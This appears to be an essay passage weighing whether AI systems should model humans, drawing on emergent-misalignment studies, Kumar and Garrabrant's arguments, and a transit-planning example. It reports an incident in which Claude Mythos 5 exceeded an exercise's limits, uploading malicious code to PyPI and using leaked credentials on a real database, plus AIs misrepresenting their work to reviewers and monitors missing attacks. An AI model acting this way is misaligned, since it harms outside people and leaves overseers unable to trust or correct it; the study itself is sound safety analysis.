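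The code examples are very unlikely to have erased what GPT-4o knew about people. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a misaligned model keeps some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to about 41%. They then pushed its activations along a direction that represented honesty in the original model. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46% to as much as 79%, higher than the original model's 56%, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to between 21% and 24%. The misaligned model therefore still had a usable representation of honesty, but the experiment didn't test whether it had kept a representation of what its users wanted.

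*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models learned to write the insecure code before they became misaligned, so developers could avoid the problem by stopping training early. The term also covers several problems, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate of bad answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

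One explanation is that the model treats bad code as evidence about its author. A malicious programmer probably has other bad qualities, and a model trained on text about many such people can reproduce them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a representation of character that exists before the extra training. Keeping that representation out of the activations during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to a model that had not had the extra training caused the misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes similar work by Wang and colleagues, who found features for a "misaligned persona" that control the effect.

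If this explanation is right, the failure depends on what the model has learned about people. A system trained on no examples of malicious people might have learned only to write bad code. So emergent misalignment is also evidence for the researchers who want to build systems that don't model people.

### Models that pursued the task and ignored everyone else

Experiments like these are designed to make models misbehave. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which nobody had intended any harm. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems.

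The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain Python package, and that nobody had registered the package's name. It then uploaded malicious code under that name to PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a real firm's database.

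Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that uploading such a package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people. It then decided that the internet it had reached was probably simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

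Anthropic also replayed the incident with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to the plan, stronger signs of a real system led it to say that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

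The model evidently had information about what outsiders would object to, since it could state the objection, but this information had little effect on what it did. It was also pursuing one human want, because its instructions told it to find the secret. Whether a system pursues human wants therefore depends on whose wants are meant, since it can serve the person who gave it a task at everyone else's expense.

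These tests ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't expect the same behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Training may reduce such behaviour without fixing it everywhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results from having AI agents design extra training against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that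 the agents hadn't trained for, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already measure, while Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits. Hubinger, who proposed STEM AI, takes a similar view of the wider problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current language models pretty well aligned and says that choosing between the idealised values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human would be a close call, but he is still very worried about future systems.

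### The case for leaving people out

A system may be safer without knowledge of people if that knowledge doesn't reliably make it kind. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that engineers have built a very capable AI and want it to design a city's transit system. They first run it on invented cities, and the designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

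Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI's designs more if the AI had no model of people. Engineers can only check whether a design looks good to them. An AI that models their judgement can produce designs that look good to them without being good, while an AI with no such model can make a design look good only by making it good, or by luck. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is better evidence of knowledge if the student studied the subject than if they studied only past papers.

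Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 60% of a system's designs are good, and engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the engineers, perhaps 10% of its bad designs also pass. The chance that an approved design is good is then

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%.

If the system has learned what engineers like to see, and 80% of its bad designs pass, the chance that a passing design is good falls to 63%. The engineers then learn almost nothing from the check, since 60% of the designs were good to begin with.

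Current models provide some support for this worry. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs sometimes write up their work in a way that convinces reviewers it succeeded when it didn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came with a promise of privacy, and 13% of the time otherwise. Some monitors that read models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

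Removing human text wouldn't fully solve the problem. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that when engineers reject bad-looking designs and adjust the system until its designs look better, they also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges. But if the engineers' approval is also the system's reward, the system can learn what they approve of, just as a delivery robot learns who opens the door.

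Engineers can also make their checks harder to predict, or look inside the system. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe another's activations in words and a second model to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions can contain invented details, so engineers have to confirm them with other methods.

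When a model knows it is being tested, it can behave better or worse than in real use, so the test can make it look more or less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Their guesses about what the evaluator wants may partly explain the gap.

### Bugs, manipulation and threats

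Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. One mistake could turn a system with a limited task into one that pursues some goal without limit, and another could reverse the goal's sign. After both mistakes, a system meant to solve puzzles would try to leave them unsolved, while a system meant to satisfy human preferences would try to frustrate them and would have a detailed model of how to do it.

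Developers would probably notice a reversed sign in the first test, because the system's answers would be horrible. A subtler error could survive testing. Emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of bad data made models express a wish to harm people, resembles a partial reversal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the effect strongest in the largest models. But a system with no knowledge of people could also kill them, for example by using up something they need to live. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that the very worst outcomes, such as deliberate cruelty, are more likely if the system has the information that cruelty requires.

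They also argue that a small change could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that manipulates them. Such a system could predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. The PyPI attack relied on a prediction of this kind, because it would work only if a user kept installing the same package. Other steps in the attack were purely technical. A system that knew nothing about people would be much worse at persuading someone to release it, but no worse at finding a flaw in the software that confines it.

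Accurate values could also attract threats, because someone who wants something from an AI that cares about people can threaten to hurt them. An AI that cares only about puzzles gives an extortionist no reason to hurt anyone, although he might threaten to interfere with its puzzles. The worry applies to systems that pursue human wants, since merely knowing them gives no reason to give in. The risk of extortion is also a strange reason to prefer an AI that doesn't care whether people get hurt. Better security and a firm policy of refusing such demands would address the problem more directly, as they do for governments that refuse to pay ransoms.

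### Simulated people

A model of a person might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of morally important beings inside a computation. A sufficiently powerful system might predict how a patient would react to bad news by simulating the patient in such detail that the simulation felt something. Kumar and Garrabrant think this is more likely in a system that models humans, because its models may share whatever makes humans matter morally.

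The risk of mind crime depends on how detailed the models are. A delivery robot that stores five numbers about each resident is very unlikely to be mistreating anyone by updating those numbers. Some ways of avoiding human data might increase the risk. A society of simulated agents that compete, trade and reproduce contains no models of humans, but its members might suffer, and the developer would be running the simulation for the sake of that competition.

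Kumar and Garrabrant raise a related concern that a system might, in order to predict people, unexpectedly develop a part that plans and pursues goals as people do, and that this part's goals could be harmful. They consider the added risk small because an agent trained to achieve goals in a simulated world would already be planning, with or without a model of people.

### Oversight and usefulness

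Rohin Shah, who led the research on the unbroken vase, discussed the proposal with Garrabrant in 2021. His main objection was that it conflicts with human oversight. Suppose engineers inspect how a system reasons about a transit map and correct it when the reasoning looks wrong. The system will learn what they object to, which is knowledge about them. To prevent it from learning about them, the engineers would have to give up much of their chance to find and correct bad reasoning.

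Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are different risks and that both deserve work. He thought researchers were neglecting ways to avoid human models. Shah doubted that any successful path involves very little human modelling, so he wanted much more work on oversight, though he did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This seems a sensible compromise, but it is weaker if the AI doing the physics is a language model whose training text already included marketing.

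Oversight may also become harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Engineers who correct only the written reasoning would see less of what they need to correct. Tools that read activations could help, but if engineers trained a system to pass those tools' checks, it might also learn to pass them without changing as intended.

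*Thoughts on Human Models* describes other difficulties with the proposal. Even if a system with no model of people became superb at proving theorems or building things atom by atom, it isn't obvious how that would lead to a better future, since giving everyone a powerful tool doesn't mean they will use it well. Such a system would also need a complete specification for most practical tasks, whereas a system that models humans can infer some of what is left out. Systems that model humans may also perform better, because some jobs require abilities that are hard to separate from knowledge of people.

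Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should either model humans very well or not at all, and should decide early. If they are right, a filter that removes most human text but misses some would be a poor compromise. Although nobody has tested this, a model that learned from the remaining text might know enough about people to mislead an engineer but too little to notice that a plan would upset them.

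### Two ways to design a transit system

Suppose a city gives the transit job to two systems. One learned from human text and has a good model of what passengers want. The other learned without any human data, so the planners have to give it a formula. They ask it to minimise

T = n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + … + nₖtₖ,

where each n is the number of people who make a certain journey and each t is how long it takes, subject to a budget.

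The second system finds that moving a bus route away from an estate on a hill would save 9,900 passengers three minutes each, while the estate's 100 passengers would lose an hour each. It moves the route because the total saving is 29,700 minutes and the total loss is 6,000. One of the 100 needs dialysis three times a week, but the formula gives no weight to that. It also gives no weight to people who would like to travel but stay at home because there is no bus, since they don't appear in the journey records.

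The system that models people would probably notice both problems. It might add lighting at a stop where night-shift workers wait, though nobody had asked for it. But if its training had rewarded approval, it might also give the councillors who vote on the plan very convenient service, and describe the loss of the hill route as a "simplified network".

The planners could spot the missing route on the second system's map fairly easily, because the system did not model any reason to hide it. They could then set a maximum journey time and run the system again. Each round would fix only what somebody noticed, and the planners might not think of lighting until someone had an accident. The first system would leave fewer omissions, but the planners would have less reason to assume that the remaining ones were easy to see.

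The city could also combine the two systems. The one that models people would draft the formula and a list of limits, and the other would design the routes. The draft could still favour the councillors, but planners can check a few pages of limits more thoroughly than thousands of timetable entries. The combined system would contain a human model, so it would lose some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want. The planners could recover some of that independence by running one line for a few months, timing the journeys, and asking residents on the hill how they now get to hospital.

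The system that models people seems the better choice for the timetable if the city can run such a trial, because passengers want too many things to list and the city can reverse most mistakes. For the bridges the buses cross, engineers can specify the loads and safety margins in advance, and a system that knows nothing about people would have no reason to make a weak bridge look strong.
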